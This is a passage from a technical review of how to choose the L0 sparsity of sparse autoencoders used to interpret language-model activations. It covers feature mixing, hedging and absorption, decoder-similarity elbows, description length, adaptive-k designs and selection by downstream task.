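| Tilted $f_1$ (weight 0.618) and $f_2$ | 0.276 | 0.106 | 0.153 |
| $f_1$ and an equal blend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dictionary with the lowest error has no latent for feature 2. Its "both" latent fires exactly when feature 2 is present, so it would pass a detection test. But its direction is 45 degrees away from feature 2, so using it to change feature 2 in the model would change feature 1 by the same amount. The other latent fires on only half of the inputs that contain feature 1.

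The dictionary with the "both" latent can still reconstruct better when feature 2 sometimes fires alone. Suppose feature 2 fires alone on 10% of inputs and neither feature fires on another 10%. The correct dictionary would still lose 0.4. The dictionary with the "both" latent would lose only 0.05, because that latent captures half of feature 2's squared strength when feature 2 fires alone.

### What the general theorem covers

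Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of features at right angles, for a TopK SAE with one latent per feature, tied weights and no biases. They start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$:

$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

The inputs that matter are those on which latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ is not among the $k$ largest. Call this event $A$. The correct dictionary leaves feature $j$ out of these reconstructions entirely, and the tilt puts a little of it back. On every other input the tilt changes the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. With $m_i$ and $m_j$ as the strengths of the two features, the slope of the expected error at $\varepsilon = 0$ is

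$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

Strengths are positive, so the slope is negative and a small tilt always lowers the loss. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent would move away from it even if training began there.

The theorem requires only that some inputs have more than $k$ active features, which is a weaker condition than an L0 below the true L0. Take five independent features that each fire 40% of the time. The true L0 is 2, but three or more features are active on 32% of inputs. A TopK SAE with $k$ at 2 must drop at least one feature on each of those inputs, so the theorem predicts mixing even though $k$ equals the true L0. BatchTopK can avoid this by using more latents on inputs with more active features and fewer on others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran their experiments on BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs and expect the BatchTopK results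 to hold for TopK as well, but their theorem suggests that TopK may do worse.

### Where the sign of the mixing comes from

The theorem does not match the experiments in one respect. In a toy model with five features that each fired 40% of the time, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correlated feature 0 with the other four. They set the autoencoder's L0 to 1.8, just below the true L0 of 2, and started training from the correct dictionary. With a correlation of 0.4, the other four latents each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of one another. With a correlation of −0.4, they gained a negative component of feature 0. With no correlation, the latents did not mix.

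The slope above cannot explain the last two results. It is negative for every pair of features that fire together in the required way, which implies positive mixing for uncorrelated and anti-correlated features too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof relies on $m_i m_j$ being positive throughout $A$, which contradicts their remark that correlation sets the sign of $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$ and that anti-correlated features reverse the tilt.

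Suppose each of two features fires alone on 40% of inputs and both fire together on 10%, which gives a correlation of −0.6. With one active latent, the correct dictionary has a loss of 0.1. Tilting the first latent 13 degrees towards feature 2 lowers the loss to 0.076, while any tilt away from feature 2 raises it. So under the theorem's assumptions, even strongly anti-correlated features mix positively.

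The missing piece is probably the decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out and real SAEs have. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned feature 1 exactly. The bias learned feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, which was the share of inputs on which feature 2 fired. Once the bias supplies the average amount of feature 2, the latent can reduce error only by correcting for how that amount changes when the latent fires. For a latent that fires exactly when feature 1 does, least squares gives these values:

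| Feature 2 fires, given feature 1 | Feature 2 fires, without feature 1 | Feature 2 in the bias | Feature 2 in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The signs match what Chanin and colleagues saw when they trained SAEs on these three cases, as long as the sparsity penalty was low in the positively correlated case.

The same correction carries over to an SAE whose L0 is too low. If $b_j$ is the amount of feature $j$ in the bias and $a_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, the slope becomes

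$$-2\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,(m_j - b_j)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{latent } i \text{ on, latent } j \text{ off}\}\big]$$

This average includes inputs where feature $j$ is absent and $m_j$ is zero, so the slope can take either sign. When latent $j$ is off, the best $b_j$ is the average of $m_j$ over those inputs. The slope is then zero if feature $j$ is as strong as usual when latent $i$ fires. If feature $j$ is weaker than usual, the slope is positive, and a negative tilt lowers the error. The five-feature runs show this pattern, but *Sparse but Wrong* does not prove this version. Its theorem shows that a simplified SAE leaves the correct dictionary when it has too few active latents. The evidence that correlation governs the mixing comes from the experiments.

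The sign matters because most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". A person reading the texts that activate the latent most strongly might never notice it.

### Experiments with an L0 that is too low

The main toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* has 50 features at right angles in 100 dimensions. The most common feature fires about seven times as often as the rarest, and a random matrix sets the correlations between them. The true L0 is 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, one for each feature, at three L0s:

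| L0 | What the latents learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed features, and those for common features were worst |
| 11 | Every latent matched one feature |
| 18 | Many latents were correct and others mixed features |

They then built an SAE by hand from the 50 true directions, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the SAE trained at that L0. On 100,000 samples, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one had 4.88. On a plot of error against L0, the correct SAE would therefore look far worse than the trained one, in which no latent was right. At an L0 of 1, the trained SAE still had the lower error, even though its latents barely resembled any feature.

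*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forum post on a smaller toy model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, reports the same effect just below the true value. An SAE trained at an L0 of 4 had an error of 0.42, while the correct SAE, trained at 5 and then cut to its four strongest latents, had an error of 0.53. This comparison also suggests that, if an analyst can read only a few latents per token, it is better to train at a higher L0 and display the strongest few. Doing so adds some reconstruction error but keeps the directions intact, whereas training at the lower L0 changes them.

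The latents mix more the further L0 falls below its true value. In the five-feature model, mixing grew steadily as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents were so distorted that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could no longer match them to features. So a 15% shortfall was enough to ruin this dictionary, although the five features each fire 40% of the time, far more often than researchers expect of features in a language model.

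Starting with L0 too low can also leave an SAE with wrong features after L0 is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model, moving L0 to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and holding it there for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones. The researchers suggest that error shapes the mixed latents at a low L0, so training settles into a solution that is hard to leave. If L0 changes during training, it is therefore safer to start too high and lower it.

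### What goes wrong when L0 is too high

When an SAE has more active latents than there are active features, the correct dictionary no longer has a higher error than its rivals, but many other dictionaries can do just as well. In the two-feature case, the correct dictionary can reach zero error with two active latents. The dictionary with $f_1$ and the blend can too, if the encoder switches the first latent off when feature 2 is present. Since both have the same squared error, which one training finds depends on the initialization and other details of the run.

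Too high an L0 therefore damages latents differently from too low an L0. In the 20-feature model from *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an L0 of 6 left some latents slightly wrong and an L0 of 8 left most of them badly wrong, but no single feature leaked systematically into all the other latents in either case. Latents for rare features were damaged most, whereas at a low L0 the latents for common features went wrong first.

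In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it. Raising L0 from 15 to 45 increased recall, the share of a feature's appearances on which its latent fired. But it also produced more false alarms, which lowered precision, the share of a latent's firings on which the feature was present.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, gives an even starker example of reconstruction improving while features get worse. It counts a feature as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. Of the 32 features in its toy model, the model represented 22 well, and the recovery figures refer to those. These are the averages for TopK over three seeds:

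| L0 | Squared error | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01064 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.00031 | 0.11 |

Raising L0 from 4 to 13 cut the error by a factor of 34 but lost nearly nine-tenths of the features. Each of the 32 features was active 5% of the time, so the true L0 was at most 1.6. All four settings were above that, so the results only show what happens when L0 is too high. In the last two rows, more than eight latents were active, although the activations had only eight dimensions.

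The size of the drop is uncertain. When the audit's SAEs were retrained with fully deterministic code, the one at an L0 of 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features (82%) instead of 11%. The paper attributes the changed counts to training converging to different weights. That fits the idea that a high L0 allows many solutions, but it also makes the table's last row a poor guide to the results of another run.

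The first row also suggests that moderate excess can be harmless, since the SAE recovered every feature at an L0 of 4, at least two and a half times the true value. The test was lenient, though, because more than a hundred of the 128 latents could have been wrong without lowering the score. A latent could also match a feature's direction without detecting the feature. For two of the 22 features at an L0 of 4, the best-matching latent had a cosine above 0.999 but never fired when the feature was present. The toy model had stored each of these two features as the exact opposite of another feature, and the latent they shared fired only for that other feature.

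### Mixing, hedging and absorption

Two other faults produce latents that resemble those from a low L0, and changing L0 fixes neither. Feature hedging, which Chanin and colleagues first described, occurs when the dictionary is too narrow to give every feature a latent. The features left out mix into the latents of features they correlate with. Feature absorption occurs when one concept implies another. For example, a latent for "cities in the USA" may fail to fire on "Detroit" because a latent for Detroit fires instead, and its direction includes the general concept.

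| | Low-L0 mixing | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Squared error | Squared error | Sparsity |
| What is in short supply | Active latents | Latents in the dictionary | Neither |
| Relation between the features | Correlation | Correlation | One implies the other |
| Gets worse with | Lower L0 | Narrower dictionary | Wider dictionary |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard low-L0 mixing as a form of hedging, because in both, the SAE lacks the capacity to represent features separately and correlations let it reduce the resulting error. In the toy models, correlation alone did no harm when the SAE had enough latents and enough of them could be active.

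The two-feature example is also a case of absorption, because feature 2 fires only when feature 1 does. In its zero-error dictionary, the latent for feature 1 doesn't fire when feature 2 is present, just as the general latent doesn't fire for Detroit. If the limit were raised to two active latents, the correct dictionary would also have zero error, so squared error would no longer favour the absorbed one. But the correct dictionary uses 1.2 active latents on average and the absorbed one 0.8, so any penalty on active latents, however small, would still favour absorption. Consistent with this, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A Is for Absorption* that varying an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to solve the problem.

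The toy experiments in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* are designed to avoid absorption. Each feature's strength varies randomly from input to input, which keeps the SAE from merging a general feature into a specific one. Absorption can still occur in SAEs trained on real models, so an SAE with the correct L0 could be free of low-L0 mixing and still have unreliable latents.

Hedging also makes the best L0 depend on the width of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, they expected it to track the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 were active on average. The latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, not near 11, though hedging left them imperfect. SynthSAEBench shows the same shift at a larger scale. Its true L0 is 34, but for SAEs with a quarter as many latents as features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose 25 as a good L0 for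 most designs. The correct L0 should therefore rise as the dictionary gets wider.

On a real model, width affected hedging much more than L0 did. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, continued training, and measured how much the old latents' directions changed along the new ones. If an old latent had been carrying part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature gets its own latent. They found far more hedging in narrow dictionaries, but some at every width up to 65,536. Very low L0s seemed to increase hedging for BatchTopK, but only slightly by comparison. However, this test is designed to detect features missing from the dictionary, so it could easily fail to detect mixing between two features that already had latents and were competing to be active.

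### Does a language model have a correct L0?

All the evidence above for a correct L0 comes from data with a definite number of features, each in a fixed direction. One objection is that the features in the main toy models are at right angles to each other, which is impossible in a language model with more features than dimensions. Chaudhry and colleagues go further and say that language-model activations lead to dictionaries with many very similar directions, which violates the standard conditions for recovering sparse features.

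Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested modest overlap by squeezing their 50 features into 40 dimensions. The latents' directions were still least similar to one another near the true L0, as they had been without overlap. In the five-feature model with overlapping directions, correlated features still mixed with the expected sign. These tests answer the objection for features that overlap slightly and at random, but not for groups of nearly parallel features. However, similar directions in a trained SAE are weak evidence that the model's own features are similar, because mixing the same feature into many latents would also make their directions similar.

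A second objection is that some concepts may not be single directions. Researchers have found concepts that a model represents as a circle, and features might more generally occupy curved surfaces, called manifolds. An SAE could cover a circle with four latents or forty. The number active at any point would depend on how finely the SAE divided the circle, so the concept would not add a fixed amount to the true L0.

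Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SynthSAEBench is a best case. Its features are linear by construction, yet no SAE they tested recovered them perfectly. The best design reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974. An SAE that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to succeed under worse ones. This is a good argument that SAEs have faults that nonlinear features cannot explain. It gives less support to the idea of a correct L0, because a setting that works under ideal conditions may have no equivalent under other conditions.

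Matching the true L0 does not always recover the true features, even in artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports synthetic tests with hyperparameters fully aligned to the data, in which three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The perfect recovery in the 50-feature model therefore depended on more than its L0, since that model was also small and gave each feature its own latent. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui et al., 2026) instead proposes reweighting the loss towards reconstructing the underlying features rather than the blended activations that the SAE receives.

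The hardest objection to answer came from a reader of *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, who asked what should happen if a model has almost infinitely many features, most of them rare or unimportant. The reader later said the question had confused L0 with dictionary size. The reply was that L0 depends on how many features are active at once, and that "there's still hopefully only a small / finite number" on any given input. This separates the number of active features from the total, but it assumes that the active number is limited, as the word "hopefully" indicates. If each activation contains a few strong features and a long tail of faint ones, the number depends on how strong a feature must be to count, and a correct L0 would exist only relative to that cutoff.

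Most of these objections don't undermine the case against a very low L0, because it needs much weaker assumptions than the case for one correct value. When features are correlated and too few latents are active, blending features within a latent improves reconstruction, whether or not the number of active features is well defined. Finding a particular L0 to aim for requires evidence from the language model itself, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first look at how similar the latents' directions are to one another.

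## Checks that need no labels, and methods that set sparsity themselves

When an SAE has too few active latents, many of its latents take in parts of the same features, so their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this similarity to detect an L0 that is too low. The measurement uses only the decoder weights, so it requires no labelled data or knowledge of the model's features.

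### Decoder similarity

Decoder similarity, $c_{dec}$, is the mean absolute cosine between pairs of latent directions. For $h$ latents with directions $w_1, \dots, w_h$, it is

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

Take three latents, each meant to represent one of three features at right angles, and a fourth feature $g$ that correlates with all three. If the latents are correct, every pair is at right angles and the decoder similarity is 0. Now suppose that each latent has mixed in some of $g$, which is the last coordinate here:

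$$w_1 = (0.8,\,0,\,0,\,0.6)\qquad w_2 = (0,\,0.8,\,0,\,0.6)\qquad w_3 = (0,\,0,\,0.8,\,-0.6)$$

Each vector has length one, so the cosine of a pair is the sum of the products of their coordinates. This is 0.36 for the first two latents and −0.36 for each of the other two pairs. The decoder similarity is the average of their absolute values, 0.36. A plain average would be −0.12, because the positive and negative cosines partly cancel. Avoiding this cancellation matters because latents take in negative amounts of features that rarely occur with their own.

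In general, if latents $i$ and $j$ contain a shared feature with weights $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Mixing one feature into two or more latents therefore always raises decoder similarity when the true features are at right angles. If $w_1$ were the only latent that contained $g$, the decoder similarity would still be 0.

Features in a language model overlap, so decoder similarity never reaches zero. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have a mean absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.017 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect systematic mixing to stand out from this background, but it has to be fairly strong. If every latent contained one shared feature with a weight of 0.3, the mean absolute cosine would rise to about 0.09, but with a weight of 0.05 it would rise by less than 1%.

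Latents can also have similar directions because they duplicate each other. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses the cosine between decoder directions to measure redundancy, since two latents can write nearly the same direction even when their encoders differ. But a few duplicates hardly affect the average cosine. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so a thousand pairs of exact copies would add only about 0.000002 to the average. Comparing each latent with its nearest neighbour is a better way to find duplicates.

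### Taking the elbow

To use decoder similarity, a trainer computes it for every SAE in a sweep and plots it against L0. Starting at the dense end, the trainer follows the curve towards lower L0s and stops at the elbow, just before decoder similarity jumps. The elbow may not be the lowest point on the curve. These made-up values extend the invented sweep from earlier:

| L0 | Decoder similarity |
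|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0390 |
| 20 | 0.0330 |
| 40 | 0.0270 |
| 80 | 0.0220 |
| 160 | 0.0185 |
| 320 | 0.0183 |
| 640 | 0.0182 |

Decoder similarity is lowest at 640, but the three densest SAEs differ so little that another random seed could move the minimum. The elbow is at 160, because going from 160 to 80 raises decoder similarity by 0.0035, more than ten times the difference between 640 and 160.

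In the 50-feature toy model, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. To test for the same pattern in language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and used three seeds for each L0. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, like the toy model's. The Gemma curve also rose sharply at low L0s, but its minimum was somewhere in a long, shallow stretch at higher L0s.

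In both models, the elbow was near an L0 of 200. Sparse probing, which predicts labelled concepts from a few latents, also worked best there. For SAEs trained on a billion tokens each on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, decoder similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and about 250–300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 for that layer at around 200–250.

The elbow rule requires no labels, but the evidence for it on language models comes mostly from labelled tasks. In the toy models, the minimum was enough to find the true L0. On layer 5 of Gemma, the main reason to prefer the elbow is that probing performance peaked at the elbow. The match with probing was imperfect, particularly at high L0s. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied only three layers of Gemma and one of Llama, because sweeping every layer would have taken too much compute.

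They therefore recommend using decoder similarity alongside other signals, and trust it more to rule out an L0 that is clearly too low than to find the exact optimum. They think it is most useful where no labelled benchmarks exist, for example for SAEs trained on biology or chemistry models.

If two L0s near the elbow look equally good, the higher one is probably safer. *Position* (2025), a paper on how consistently SAEs learn the same features across training runs, tested TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 40 features and a true L0 of 8. Recovery was best with $k$ at 8, and setting $k$ too low did more harm than setting it too high.

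### How public SAEs compare

Most public SAEs have an L0 well below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0s of SAEs listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs. Most were below 100, and low values were common even for SAEs trained on large models. They therefore consider most SAEs in use too sparse.

That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The estimate of 200–250 comes from one layer of one model at one dictionary width, while the survey covers many models, layers and widths. The correct L0 should rise with width, so a narrower public SAE might need fewer active latents, but a wider one would not.

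The published suites described earlier also stay below an L0 of 200, with a highest target of 150 in Gemma Scope 2 and a highest $k$ of 100 in Qwen-Scope. If the correct L0 for those models is also around 200, the densest SAE in each suite would be the closest available.

### When one L0 is both too low and too high

In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) object that cosines between decoder directions don't capture how an SAE behaves on data. In a second check, which does use data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso project training activations onto each latent's direction and plot a histogram of the results.

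Mixing makes this histogram wider. Suppose an activation contains only the shared feature $g$ from the example above, at strength 10. The three correct latents would all have projections of 0, while the mixed ones would have projections of 6, 6 and −6, even though none of the features they are meant to represent is present. With many such latents, the values spread out on both sides of zero.

The histograms for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B looked like this:

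| L0 | Shape of the histogram |
|---|---|
| 10 | Wide bell around zero |
| 200 | Much narrower bell |
| 750 | Narrower still, with a large hump above 10 |
| 2,000 | Wide bell around zero |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750, some latents had become cleaner while others had started to mix features. That L0 would then be too low for the first group and too high for the second.

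This can happen because a trained BatchTopK SAE uses one threshold for all its latents. Suppose one latent's feature is present whenever the latent's value exceeds 2, and another's only when its value exceeds 6. With a shared threshold of 4, the first latent misses its feature between 2 and 4, and the second fires wrongly between 4 and 6. Lowering the threshold raises L0 and makes the first latent more accurate but the second less accurate, so no single L0 is right for both.

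JumpReLU SAEs can avoid this problem because each latent has its own threshold. At high L0s, their decoder similarity rose much less than that of BatchTopK SAEs, and they did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing. Their thresholds also varied more across latents as L0 increased, which fits this explanation. Someone who is unsure of the correct L0 and would rather set it too high than too low therefore has a reason to choose JumpReLU.

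### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compare SAEs by how briefly they can describe an activation. They imagine sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit which latent it is and how strong it is. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, the description length per token is at most about

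$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

For a GPT-2 Small SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible 128-token text, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The formula gives 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

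The formula gives how much sparser a wider SAE must be to shorten the description. Doubling the dictionary to 50,000 latents adds one bit per active latent, so the wider SAE must reach the same accuracy with an L0 of 62 or less instead of 65.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the description-length criterion on SAEs with the same reconstruction error, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Very sparse, wide SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits, while dense, narrow ones learned small fragments. Description length was shortest for SAEs between these extremes, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

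Description length can also favour a different dictionary from the one with the lowest L0. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". If each feature is either fully present or absent, the two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, and the only information to send is which latents fire:

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
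|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-latent dictionary has the lower L0 in both cases. Its description is shorter only when A and B usually occur together, so minimizing description length avoids some needless splitting.

To apply the criterion, a trainer sets the largest acceptable error, then trains several SAEs that stay within it. The trainer rounds the latent activations as coarsely as that limit allows, calculates each SAE's description length, and picks the SAE with the shortest.

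Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length cannot choose an L0 for a given width, because it requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction. In an ordinary sweep, width is fixed and reconstruction changes with L0. If the number of bits per strength is also fixed, description length is proportional to L0, so the criterion picks the sparsest SAE within the error limit. This is the same as using an accuracy floor, and the user still has to justify the limit. An SAE with mixed features may also meet the limit at a lower L0 than a correct one. Description length is more useful for choosing between widths.

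### Designs that choose the number of active latents

Some SAE designs determine the number of active latents automatically, often separately for each input. The user no longer chooses L0 or $k$ directly, but usually has to choose another setting instead.

Top-AFA, from Lee and colleagues, chooses how many latents to keep by comparing two lengths. If latent directions are at right angles, an activation has the same length as the vector of latent strengths that rebuilds it. The SAE therefore adds latents from strongest to weakest and stops where the two lengths are closest. For the "Canada" strengths of 6, 3, 2 and 1, the running lengths are 6, 6.7, 7 and 7.07. If the activation had a length of 7, the SAE would keep three latents.

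Since real directions overlap, Lee and colleagues derive a bound on how far apart the two lengths can be. For $h$ latents, the bound gives an upper limit only if no two directions have a cosine above $1/(h-1)$. This threshold is about 0.00008 for the 12,288 latents they used on GPT-2 Small. Even the artificial features in SynthSAEBench had cosines of about 0.15 with their closest neighbours, so the bound offers no real assurance.

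Top-AFA also needs an extra loss that penalises any difference between the two lengths. The weight of that loss strongly affects L0, as these results for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small show:

| Weight | L0 | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.0002 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.0002 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.0291 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.1321 |

Lee and colleagues recommend a weight of 1/32 but say they cannot explain why it works best. At that weight, the top-AFA SAE has more than twice as many active latents as the model has dimensions, while a BatchTopK SAE reached the same error with 1,024 active latents. At the lowest weight, top-AFA's L0 is closer to a practical value, but its error is five times that of a TopK SAE with $k = 256$.

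*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict $k$ for each input. During training, a smooth version of TopK selection lets the network learn from the reconstruction error. A penalty takes effect as the average predicted $k$ approaches a chosen target. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, targets of 20, 80 and 320 produced L0s of 18, 74 and 302. SoftSAE therefore learns how to vary $k$ between inputs, but the trainer still sets the target average. Training took about 6 hours, compared with 2.5 for the other designs.

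On images, SoftSAE assigned more latents to scenes with text or several objects than to scenes with a single object on a plain background. But covering parts of an image with black rectangles lowered the predicted $k$ less than blurring did. Stępień and colleagues think the network partly treats sharp artificial edges as content, so its predictions reflect more than the number of concepts.

*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) sets $k$ according to how complex a text is. GPT-4.1 mini rated texts from 0 to 10, and Yao and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict the ratings from a model's activations. A formula then converts each prediction into a $k$ between a chosen minimum and maximum. On Pythia 160M, the SAE used from 103 latents for simple texts to 394 for complex ones. The method still needs labels, because the regression is fitted to the ratings. The ratings also don't measure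 how many latents a text needs, only how complex it is relative to other texts, so the chosen minimum and maximum still determine the overall L0.

The sparsemax design from Wang and colleagues comes closest to having no sparsity setting. The SAE scores every latent against the activation, subtracts a threshold from the scores and sets any negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the remaining values add to 1. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.55, which leaves two active latents with values of 0.65 and 0.35. Halving the scores would leave three active latents, and multiplying them by four would leave one. The number of active latents therefore depends on the scale of the scores, which training adjusts only to improve reconstruction.

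Wang and colleagues trained this SAE on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that the SAE used an average of 24 latents per image. They then retrained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with a $k$ of 24 instead of the usual 32. The SAEs with a $k$ of 24 did better at classifying photographs of food in eight of ten comparisons. They tried no other values, so the test does not show that 24 is the best choice.

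JumpReLU SAEs may settle near a good L0 without any special mechanism. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the toy model with a true L0 of 11, using a training method from Anthropic, and L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. A flat stretch in a plot of L0 against penalty weight could therefore be another sign of the correct L0, though they showed this only on toy data. Bussmann and colleagues' penalty weights for Gemma 2 2B show no flat stretch between L0s of 16 and 64, but a flat stretch near 200 would be outside that range.

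Trainers can also choose a penalty weight without labels. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TopK SAEs for images and chooses the penalty's weight by reconstruction and by a score for whether each latent represents a single concept. Neither measure uses labels, so labelled tests can still check the result independently.

These are the settings that each approach leaves to the trainer:

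| Approach | What the trainer still chooses |
|---|---|
| Description length | Largest acceptable error |
| Top-AFA | Weight of the length-matching loss |
| SoftSAE | Target average and maximum $k$, weight and sharpness of the penalty, temperature of the smooth selection |
| AdaptiveK | Minimum and maximum $k$, steepness of the formula between them |
| Sparsemax | No explicit sparsity setting, though the design fixes the sum at 1 |
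| JumpReLU | Penalty weight |
| *Beyond the Hard Budget* | $k$ and the penalty weight |

### Searching for L0 during training

An automatic search would remove the need to train a whole sweep. The controller that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built for SynthSAEBench only steers L0 to a target that the trainer has already chosen. In *Sparse but Wrong*, they tried to find the target automatically by minimizing decoder similarity within a single run.

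Every 100 training steps, their method measures how decoder similarity has responded to the last change in L0, $\delta$, and estimates the slope of the curve:

$$s = \frac{c_{dec}^{\,new} - c_{dec}^{\,old}}{\delta}$$

An optimizer then moves L0 in the direction that should lower decoder similarity. Decoder similarity changes little just above the correct L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a small downward push equal to 10% of the slope's size. Their published formula subtracts this amount from the slope. Under ordinary gradient descent, that would push L0 up instead of down, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign.

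The search should start with too many active latents and reduce the number slowly. Wrong features learned at a low L0 can persist after L0 is corrected, as they did in the toy model, so even a brief drop too low could do lasting damage. Overshooting is easy because decoder similarity takes many steps to respond to a change in L0 and fluctuates from step to step. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the similarity over ten steps to reduce the noise, and they limit how far L0 can move at once.

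The search worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. A trainer would have to choose five settings instead of one: the starting L0, the size of the downward push, the optimizer's learning rate, and the smallest and largest allowed steps. All five had a big effect on how quickly L0 fell.

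## Choosing by performance on a downstream task

A user with a specific task in mind can test SAEs with several L0s on that task and keep the one that does best. The best L0 depends heavily on the task. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that sparser SAEs often had more interpretable latents, but SAEs with L0s above 400 scored best on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts.

### The procedure

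The use has to be specific enough to score, such as "flag spam in users' messages" rather than "understand the model." The metric should measure that use as directly as possible. For flagging spam, it could be the accuracy of a classifier that reads a few latents. For steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change its output, it could be a rating of the output.

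The user next divides the labelled data into three parts: a training set for picking latents and fitting classifiers, a selection set for comparing L0s, and a test set, used only once, for the chosen SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) kept at least 100 test examples for each of 113 classification tasks. If a task had more than 128 other examples, they trained on 80% of those and used 20% for selection. For tasks with 13 to 128 other examples, they used six-fold cross-validation, in which they trained on five-sixths of the examples, scored the remaining sixth, and repeated until they had scored every example once.

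Scoring every SAE in a sweep can take little time. On an RTX 3090 GPU, Karvonen and colleagues needed 15 minutes of preparation and 3 minutes per SAE for sparse probing. RAVEL, a test that edits facts in the model, took 45 minutes of preparation and 45 minutes per SAE. At those rates, a sweep of seven L0s with five seeds each would take 2 hours for sparse probing and 27 hours for RAVEL.

The user also needs a baseline that does not involve an SAE, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues first used selection data to pick among five baseline methods, then added SAE classifiers to the options and checked whether the test score improved. On Gemma 2 9B, with plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. A sweep over L0 would still have found a best value, but someone who only wanted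 a classifier would have done slightly better on average without an SAE.

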